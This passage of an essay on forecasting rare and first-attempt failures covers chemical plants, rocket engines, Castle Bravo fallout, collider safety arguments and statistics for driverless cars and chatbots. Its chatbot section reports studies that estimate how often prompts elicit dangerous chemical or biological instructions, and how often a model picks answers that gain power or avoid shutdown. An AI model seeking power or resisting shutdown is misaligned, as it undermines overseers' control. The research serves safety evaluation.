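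Suppose a plant handles liquids, has two new steps and a waste score of 2, and takes half of its equations from earlier plants. The formula predicts that it will produce about 75% of its designed output. If all of its equations came from earlier plants, the prediction would rise to about 91%. Theory was evidently a poor substitute for measurements, which may partly explain why plants that handled solids averaged 49% of their designed output, compared with 84% for the others. The solids plants had much less data from earlier plants, and Merrow and colleagues suspected that the theory of how solids behave was also more primitive. A superhuman AI might be able to improve that theory, which would reduce the shortfall without anyone building a plant first.

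Unlike the experience with the Shuttle, Merrow and colleagues' results did not link shortfalls to the number of new combinations of proven steps in a plant, although they had expected such combinations to cause trouble. The total number of steps did not help to explain the shortfalls either, once they had taken the other factors into account. Unexpected interactions may matter less in a chemical plant than in a rocket, where the parts sit close together under extreme heat and vibration and a small fault can destroy the vehicle in seconds.

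The formula accounts for 90% of the variation among the plants, but Merrow and colleagues chose its terms to fit those same plants, so it would probably be less accurate for others. Planners could know most of these facts long before construction. They could not tell which pump or reactor would fail, but they could have expected a plant with several new steps to fall well short of its target. The analyst who estimated the Shuttle's risk from earlier boosters used a similar approach. A forecaster can often predict roughly how badly first attempts will go without being able to prevent the individual failures.

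Benjamin and colleagues compared a landmark American assessment of nuclear power risk from the 1970s with later experience. The assessment predicted one core meltdown for every 20,000 years of reactor operation, but three accidents with core melting occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 5,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. Two of the three, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years and involved causes that the risk analyses had left out, including inadequate control-room instruments and unexpected actions by operators. These figures cover commercial reactors of all ages, so they do not measure how often the first reactor of a new design fails.

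### Rocket engines designed by software

If better calculation could prevent first-attempt failures, rocket engines designed by software should be an early example. Noyron, a program from the Dubai company LEAP 71, turns a list of requirements into a complete engine design. Although press reports call it AI, it relies on physics and engineering rules, unlike a language model, which learns from large amounts of text.

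In June 2024, LEAP 71 tested a small 3D-printed engine designed by Noyron, and it worked on the first try, according to *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*. Airborne Engineering, the British company that ran the test site, confirms in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) that the engine produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust in a long burn. A later engine was an aerospike, an unusual type whose exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. It also fired on the first try, according to *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine*, a product sheet from Fraunhofer ILT, a German institute that worked on it.

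LEAP 71 has since tested two 20-kilonewton engines, one of them an aerospike, less than three weeks after setting their requirements, as 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports. These results are promising, but they come mostly from the company and its partners, and there is no comparable record of how often engines designed by people work on their first test. The engines are also small compared with the main engines on a Falcon 9, which each produce more than 800 kilonewtons. A 200-kilonewton aerospike designed by Noyron would be a harder test. LEAP 71 and its customer Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that the engine was complete and that they planned to fire it later in the year.

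An engine that works on a test stand can still fail in flight, and many launch failures have other causes. Liquid-fuelled engines caused 5 of the 15 failures in Cross and Vesely's data. Stage separation caused three, and the fairing, the shell around the satellite that must open and fall away, caused another three. If all five liquid-fuelled engines on their hypothetical rocket were perfect, its chance of failing on its first flight would fall from 13.4% to about 7%.

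A superhuman AI could reduce the remaining risk by checking every drawing and installation record for mistakes, and by simulating interactions that people had not thought to examine. Cross and Vesely assume that finding and correcting every hidden defect before launch would make the first flight about as safe as the eleventh, with a 1.3% chance of failure. They also warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and designers cannot predict those from past failures.

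Computer-designed engines may help more by making trial and error faster. TCT Magazine reported that LEAP 71 had been testing a new engine design every 30 days. Engineers who can build engines that quickly can risk destroying some in ground tests, where instruments record what went wrong and no satellite or crew is at risk.

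## Nuclear tests: relying on a calculation that may be wrong

The physicists who built the first nuclear bombs had to trust calculations about dangers they could not test on a small scale, whereas rocket engineers can destroy a few engines on a test stand to find their faults. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. But before the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, they wrongly calculated that harmful fallout would miss the inhabited islands nearby.

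### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which heats the nuclei around them. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, worried that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this "the ultimate catastrophe", as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculations in 1946, the year after the Trinity test, in Los Alamos National Laboratory report LA-602.

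The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take up some of the heat and give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. This radiation passes easily through air, so it escapes without keeping the region hot. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists assumed the worst, that nuclei would react every time they touched. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

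The scientists found it disquieting that the ratio of losses to gains shrank as the temperature rose, falling to about 1.6 at over 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to that temperature, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one with their energy. That would require the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, by the report's figures, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

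The report still ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". The argument's strength was that it needed only an upper limit on the unknown reaction rate, not an accurate value, and the bombs of the time were far too small to come near the danger.

### Castle Bravo

Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). The bomb exploded on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15.

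The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged one of the two natural forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. The fuel also contained a lot of lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as almost inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, and still leave a neutron free to split lithium-6.

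Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Scientists had underestimated the reaction. A paper published on the day of the test gave a value for one route to tritium that was about a sixth of the total Los Alamos estimated that July. But Los Alamos later recalculated the explosion with modern computer programs and found that lithium-7 added little to the yield. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in how it treated materials under extreme pressure, and think the reason may never be fully understood.

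The yield may also have been less of a surprise than most accounts suggest. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons. But *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a message sent eleven days before the test in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons. They did not expect a yield that high but wanted safety planners to allow for it.

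### Why the fallout reached the islands

Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, so the mistake that harmed people was in the fallout model. After a 10.4-megaton test called Mike in 1952, scientists accounted for only about 5% of the debris. The rest seemed to have risen into the stratosphere and stayed there until it was no longer dangerous. Planners therefore assumed that Bravo's fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide. Instead, the top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across and dropped coarse coral particles within hours.

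The planners had tried to be cautious. They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles than had been considered necessary in earlier studies, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These precautions changed numbers in the model but didn't help, because the model had the wrong source for the fallout.

Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the uninhabited north of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. It looked like snow where people lived, and children played in it, according to the National Security Archive's *It's the 70th anniversary of the Castle Bravo nuclear test* (2024). The fallout also sickened 23 Japanese fishermen on the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died.

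The Americans took about two days to evacuate 239 islanders and 28 of their own weather observers. Simon, Bouville and colleagues estimate in *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* that adults on Rongelap received an average thyroid dose of about 7,600 milligrays from radioactive material they took in. Young children received about three times as much. By comparison, Makhijani (2025) gives an average of 170 milligrays in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* for people evacuated from the town of Pripyat after the Chernobyl accident.

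Simon and colleagues expect the Marshall Islands tests to cause about 170 cancers in total, in addition to the roughly 10,600 that would have occurred anyway. Makhijani cites government estimates as high as 500. The people of Rongelap are still in exile.

Scientists could have gathered better evidence before the test. They first sampled the open ocean for fallout later in 1954, at short notice, after Bravo had shown the need. If they had done so after Mike, they might have found some of the missing 95%. One of them, Harold Plank, had already reported possible fallout from the top of Mike's cloud.

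A rule about distance would have protected the islanders without any model of the fallout. Makhijani notes that after Trinity, the chief of radiological safety advised against testing a bomb of that size within 150 miles of where people lived. Rongelap was closer to Bikini than that, and Bravo was hundreds of times more powerful than Trinity. By 1948, the US military had also concluded that most of the Marshall Islands did not meet its weather requirements for a test site. Greenpeace Germany funded Makhijani's report. Kunkle and Ristvet, who defend the planners against charges of recklessness, worked for the weapons establishment. But even if the planners made an honest mistake about the cloud, they could have avoided harming the islanders by testing somewhere more remote.

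### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A calculation of risk gives the chance of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance of a flawed argument followed by a disaster is then one in a million, while the chance of a disaster despite a sound argument is just under one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times what the report states, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

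The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. It would hardly change an estimate of 10%, but it could be much larger than an estimate like the 1 in 100,000 that NASA managers gave for losing a Space Shuttle.

Serious flaws are common enough to make this a practical concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases. Error rates may be lower in nuclear and particle physics, but they would have to be enormously lower before we could take a stated risk of one in a billion at face value.

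### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and stars have survived them. From this they calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year.

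The safety argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit, so the conclusion held despite the flaw.

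The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it might create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe, each of which would still hold if the earlier ones failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays, without harm. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

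Ord and colleagues praise this structure but think it leaves too much unsettled. Suppose society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so the chance of destroying it would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no justification for assuming a figure that low.

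Mangano has since been quoted as putting the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

### Are the inputs only guesses?

An obvious objection to the formula is that nobody knows the chance of a flaw, or the chance of disaster given a flaw. In the example above, if the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would stay at one in a billion. If it were one in ten, the total would be one in 10,000. The answer can vary by a factor of 100,000 depending on a guess.

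*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough expert estimates are all there is when a choice cannot be avoided, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues add that their method matters even to people who doubt it. If the report's estimate of one in a billion has a 90% chance of being right, and their estimate of one in a million has a 10% chance, the combined risk is still about one in ten million.

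These replies justify distrusting a tiny stated risk, but they do not provide a reliable estimate to replace it. The record of similar arguments gives some idea of how often they fail, but there is no such record for the chance that a failed argument leads to the end of the world. That chance should be much lower when nobody can describe how the disaster would happen. Ord and colleagues make this point with the example of dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it.

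### What greater intelligence changes

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. A calculation error caused the loss of a Mars probe in 1999, after one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The Bravo planners made a model error when they modelled the debris as a narrow column. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

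AI can already write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, and the same methods could remove nearly all calculation errors from a safety analysis. Suppose the chance of a calculation error is one in a thousand, and the chance of an error in the theory or model is two in a thousand. Eliminating calculation errors would reduce the total chance of a flaw by about a third. A computer could have confirmed every calculation behind the Bravo fallout plot, which assumed a column 15 miles wide, but it could not have discovered from the mathematics alone that this width was much too small.

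A more capable reasoner could also improve the theory and the model, sometimes without new experiments. Bates and Chadwick point out that by 1954, physicists knew enough about lithium-7 to expect it to produce tritium. The Los Alamos estimate of July 1954 relied mostly on existing measurements and was within 8% of the modern value. A superhuman AI could probably have made that estimate before the test. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, it would still have predicted the wrong yield after correcting this error in the physics.

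An AI could also look for several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if one AI produces both, it may make the same mistake in each, and the chance that both are flawed could be close to one in a thousand. Evidence from nature, such as the survival of dense stars, is a better safeguard because it does not depend on who is reasoning. The Bravo planners had little comparable evidence, since no natural event closely resembled a hydrogen bomb exploding on a coral reef.

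### Certifying weapons without exploding them

Public anger over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States kept testing underground until 1992, when it began a moratorium, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Its weapons laboratories have since had to vouch for its bombs without exploding them. The National Academies report that the directors of three laboratories tell the Secretary of Energy each year whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether nuclear tests need to resume.

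The laboratories rely on computer simulations and experiments with parts of a weapon. For example, they can set off the ordinary explosives around a harmless substitute for the plutonium and X-ray it as the blast crushes it. Since 2001, they have combined the results using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

A hydrogen bomb works in stages, and each must do enough to set off the next. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calls these requirements "gates". For example, the first stage, a fission bomb, must release enough energy to ignite the second. The margin, M, is the difference between the expected performance and the minimum needed. The uncertainty, U, covers possible errors in both figures. The laboratories want M/U to be greater than 1, so that the weapon should still work even if the errors are as large as they think plausible.

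Suppose the second stage needs at least 6 units of energy and the simulation predicts it will get 9, a margin of 3. If the uncertainty is 2, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.5 and the weapon passes. If scientists then discover that ageing could affect the plutonium more than they thought, the uncertainty might rise to 4 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. The best prediction would still be that the weapon works, but the laboratories could no longer be confident of it. They could restore the ratio by doing experiments that reduce the uncertainty or by changing the weapon to increase the margin.

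The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped, and the method depends heavily on their results. Scientists can check whether a simulation reproduces past explosions, and they can start from designs that have worked. The National Academies describe a proposed warhead, WR-1, whose designers began with tested designs and increased the energy of the first stage to widen the margin.

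Past tests are less informative about where failure begins, because designers usually tested weapons they expected to work and rarely measured how far performance could fall before a weapon failed. The minimum in the ratio may therefore come partly from simulation. If the simulation leaves something out, both the margin and the uncertainty can be wrong, just as the Bravo planners' precautions failed because their model was wrong. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) found that the method needed refining and better management, and in 2009 the National Academies called it "sound and valuable".

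A superhuman AI could write more accurate simulations, learn more from the old test records and choose the component experiments that would reduce the uncertainty most. That may be enough for a weapon that differs only slightly from one that has already exploded. For a radically new design, it would have no record of a similar explosion to check its simulation against. Bravo's designers were in much the same position with the first American solid-fuel hydrogen bomb.

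## Driverless cars and chatbots: showing that a failure is rare

Unlike weapons laboratories, which can no longer explode a bomb to check their calculations, the makers of driverless cars and chatbots can test their products millions of times. But people use these products far more often than their makers test them, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test.

### The rule of three

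Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of every other use. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a clean record would be surprising. By the usual standard, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, so the largest p that is still compatible with the record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

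p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone cannot show it. A tester needs ten times as many uses without a failure to support a claim that the rate is ten times lower.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

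The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, they would have to drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that they were safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A safer car's death rate is also harder to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and 88 billion for a car ten times safer.

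### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's best case. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 180 instead of about 1,020.

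Chance cannot explain differences this large. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the probability of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a billion billion. The comparison is less certain. Waymo publishes the figures itself, but they come from crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and other researchers have reviewed the method. Waymo also raises the injury figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

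The record establishes much less about deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for them, and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, about three people would have died over this distance. Waymo's three or so serious crashes could include no fatal ones, which would be encouraging but would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard, or they could all be fatal, which would be no better than the national average. (The national rate covers motorways, country roads and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to what human drivers would have done on Waymo's streets.)

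A large advantage is easier to demonstrate than a small one. If Waymo's cars prevent four-fifths of deaths, 580 million miles of driving would give the company a better than 80% chance of showing that their death rate is below the national rate. Quartz (2026) puts their total at just over 220 million miles in March, so they drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace they would reach 580 million in early 2028.

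Kalra and Paddock argued that test driving could not show that failures were rare before the cars went on sale, and nothing since has contradicted them. Waymo collected most of its miles by running a taxi service, so its early passengers accepted a risk that nobody had yet measured.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers set a much stricter standard for the software that flies an aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, says the chance of failure on a flight of 1 to 10 hours typically has to be between one in ten million and one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer running day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 computers.

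Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which researchers tested a program until it failed, fixed the fault and tested it again. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, but on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If each fix had kept cutting the failure rate to about a quarter, the researchers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years, because the faults that survive testing rarely cause failures.

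Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, arrived at a similar limit in the same year by working out what a clean record predicts. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that before the test every value of λ seems equally plausible. The chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so after a clean test the high values of λ have become unlikely. Averaging over the values that remain plausible, the chance of surviving another s hours is

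∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

with the integral running over all positive values of λ. If s equals t, the answer is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, only an even chance of getting through a second year. Another common way of representing ignorance about λ gives 71% instead. Neither figure is anywhere near what an aircraft needs.

These results limit what a tester can demonstrate, not how reliable a program can be. A flight-control program might contain no faults, but its test record would look the same as that of one with a fault that appears once in a million years.

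### What other evidence adds

Engineers almost always know more about a system than its test record shows. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, objects to Kalra and Paddock's framing of the problem for this reason. Nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers already had.

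Suppose there is good reason to be 90% confident that a car will cause only one death per billion miles, with a 10% chance that it has a design fault that would cause one every 20 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the fault exists falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. With no earlier evidence, applying the rule of three to the same miles could not rule out a death rate nearly three times that of human drivers.

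The result depends heavily on how deadly the fault would be. If it would cause one death per 100 million miles, making the car about as dangerous as a human driver, the same clean record would reduce the chance of a fault only from 10% to 4%. The engineers' initial confidence also rests on a safety argument that may be flawed, as the one for Castle Bravo was.

A superhuman AI could probably strengthen this earlier evidence more than it could strengthen the test record. It could prove mathematically that some programs do exactly what their specifications require, so nobody would need to run them for 340,000 years. The specification could still be wrong, and for many tasks nobody can write one. For example, there is no exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of what a car's cameras record.

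Less serious events can also provide evidence. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will keep many crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if driverless cars encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and just as often.

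The rarer event must also have much the same causes as the common one. Waymo's figures show how different the causes can be. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Someone who had counted only rear-end crashes would have badly underestimated the cars' advantage at intersections, and with a different system the same method could lead them to miss a danger.

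Near misses, such as a car that swerves just in time, are even more common. Engineers can learn from them what to fix as well as how often something goes wrong, but only if someone recognises them. NASA missed such warnings before both Shuttle disasters.

Every software change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence, because a slightly different driver drove them. Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions in most of its analysis, and points out that separating them would leave too few for each version. If it had released a new version at the start of April 2026, that version would have driven about 50 million miles by the end of June. Even if no one had died in those miles, the upper limit on its death rate would still be more than five times the national rate. A higher injury rate would show up sooner, since a version with twice Waymo's usual rate would have had about 67 injury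 crashes in that time instead of 34.

Miles driven by the old version are still useful evidence, since most of the new version behaves the same way. But there is a small chance that the update introduced a new fault. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an update contains a fault that kills someone every million miles, the update adds an expected one death per billion miles, however long the previous version's record is.

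### From a thousand prompts to a deployment

Chatbots get far more use than cars, and the most popular models receive billions of prompts a day. If developers try a million prompts and see no harmful response, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million, or 3,000 harmful responses per billion prompts.

Testers can do better by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces an unwanted behaviour, to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

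Jones and colleagues start with perhaps 1,000 test prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in deployment. For each prompt they estimate the elicitation probability p, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability the model gives a particular harmful text. They then take the ten prompts with the highest p, convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. The statistics of extreme values suggests that these points should fall close to a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to the fraction that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 100,000 for the worst of 100,000 prompts. They then read the score from the line at that fraction and convert it back to a probability to get the forecast.

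If the points lie on a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third, to 2.67, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and again to 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore produce the harmful behaviour 1.7% of the time. Testers who collected one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful behaviour.

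Many prompts with a small chance of failure can together be as dangerous as one with a large chance. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful response, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Developers could use forecasts this rough to decide which dangers to investigate, but not to certify that a model is safe.

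The researchers also gave a model different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or help it avoid being shut down. A forecast is most useful when no instructions in the test set have yet made the model favour such an answer. In those cases, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, against 18 for the simpler method.

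The method assumes that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and that people may put the model to new uses. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. A billion prompts is a million times larger than a test set of 1,000, and nobody has verified that the line stays straight that far.

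### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion without waiting for the event to occur. They used very small language models and estimated how often random input would make a model produce a particular token next. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

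One approach, importance sampling, is to choose inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then correct for that choice. If an input that causes the output would normally turn up once in a million samples, but the altered sampling picks it once in a hundred, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. With this weighting, the estimate is right on average, provided that the altered sampling can reach every input that causes the output.

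In practice, the search may find none of them. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input gives it is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Their second approach therefore uses ordinary inputs instead. It records the model's internal activity on each input and splits the recording into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how often the combination would produce the rare output. About 65,000 recordings give more than 4 billion combinations. This works well only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

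Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the models had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and the outputs were single tokens. The failures that worry developers usually involve long responses or a series of actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, and that the second approach tended to overestimate their probability because its two parts were not really independent. Their own method reaches the rare event through a series of easier steps. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the final probability is one in a million, even though no single step is rare. This method was usually less biased, but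 the older method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as someone guarding against a catastrophe might. They too used models with no more than four layers.

Other researchers have moved on to larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the responses to a single prompt. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its harmful responses, and weight them by how likely the original model would be to give them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models, two of them among the most advanced, for prompts that make a model use excessive computing resources. The estimated probabilities differed greatly between models and between sets of prompts for the same model. A failure rate therefore applies to a model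 and a particular source of prompts, so a developer who guesses wrongly about how people will use the model will get the wrong rate.

### Why copies fail together

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing several computers and using the majority output. Parts wear out at different times, so two computers are unlikely to break at once. Copies of the same program don't protect against a design fault, because every copy contains it.

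Butler and Finelli considered whether programs written by separate teams would be better. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't rule out a weaker tendency to fail together. If two programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not include such a failure.

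Copies of a language model are more alike than those 27 programs, although they can still give different responses because of the random choice of words. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a bad answer, a vote among three copies reduces that to 0.03%. If the chance is 90%, the vote raises it to 97%. Voting removes errors that come from the random choice of words but makes errors that come from what the model has learned more certain. Models from different companies should share fewer weaknesses, but they learn from much of the same text, so treating their errors as independent would be unwise.

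A clean record also shows less when systems share weaknesses. Suppose 10,000 driverless cars operate in one city for a year without a certain kind of failure. If failures are independent, the record covers 3.65 million car-days, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about one per 1.2 million car-days. But if the failure happens only under conditions that affect the whole city, such as a power cut that turns off all the traffic lights, the record covers only 365 separate days. The upper limit is then a 1 in 122 chance per day that all the cars fail together, and adding more cars would not lower it.

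### Conditions that the tests left out

All of these calculations assume that the tests sample the conditions in which people will use the system. If a fraction u of future uses comes from conditions that the tests left out, the overall failure rate is

(1 − u) × p₁ + u × p₂

where p₁ is the failure rate in familiar conditions and p₂ the rate in new ones. A clean record limits only p₁. Suppose a chatbot passes a million tests, but one use in 10,000 is of a new kind and the model fails on a tenth of those. There will be 10,000 failures in a billion uses from the new kind alone, more than three times as many as the rule of three seemed to allow.

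Waymo's cars have driven in cities with little or no snow, and the published comparison leaves out motorways. The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not show how the cars would handle a blizzard, and more miles on the same streets will not show it either. Engineers know that snow is missing, so they could learn part of the answer from simulations and from driving in snow with a person at the wheel, but they cannot design such tests for a condition that nobody has thought of.

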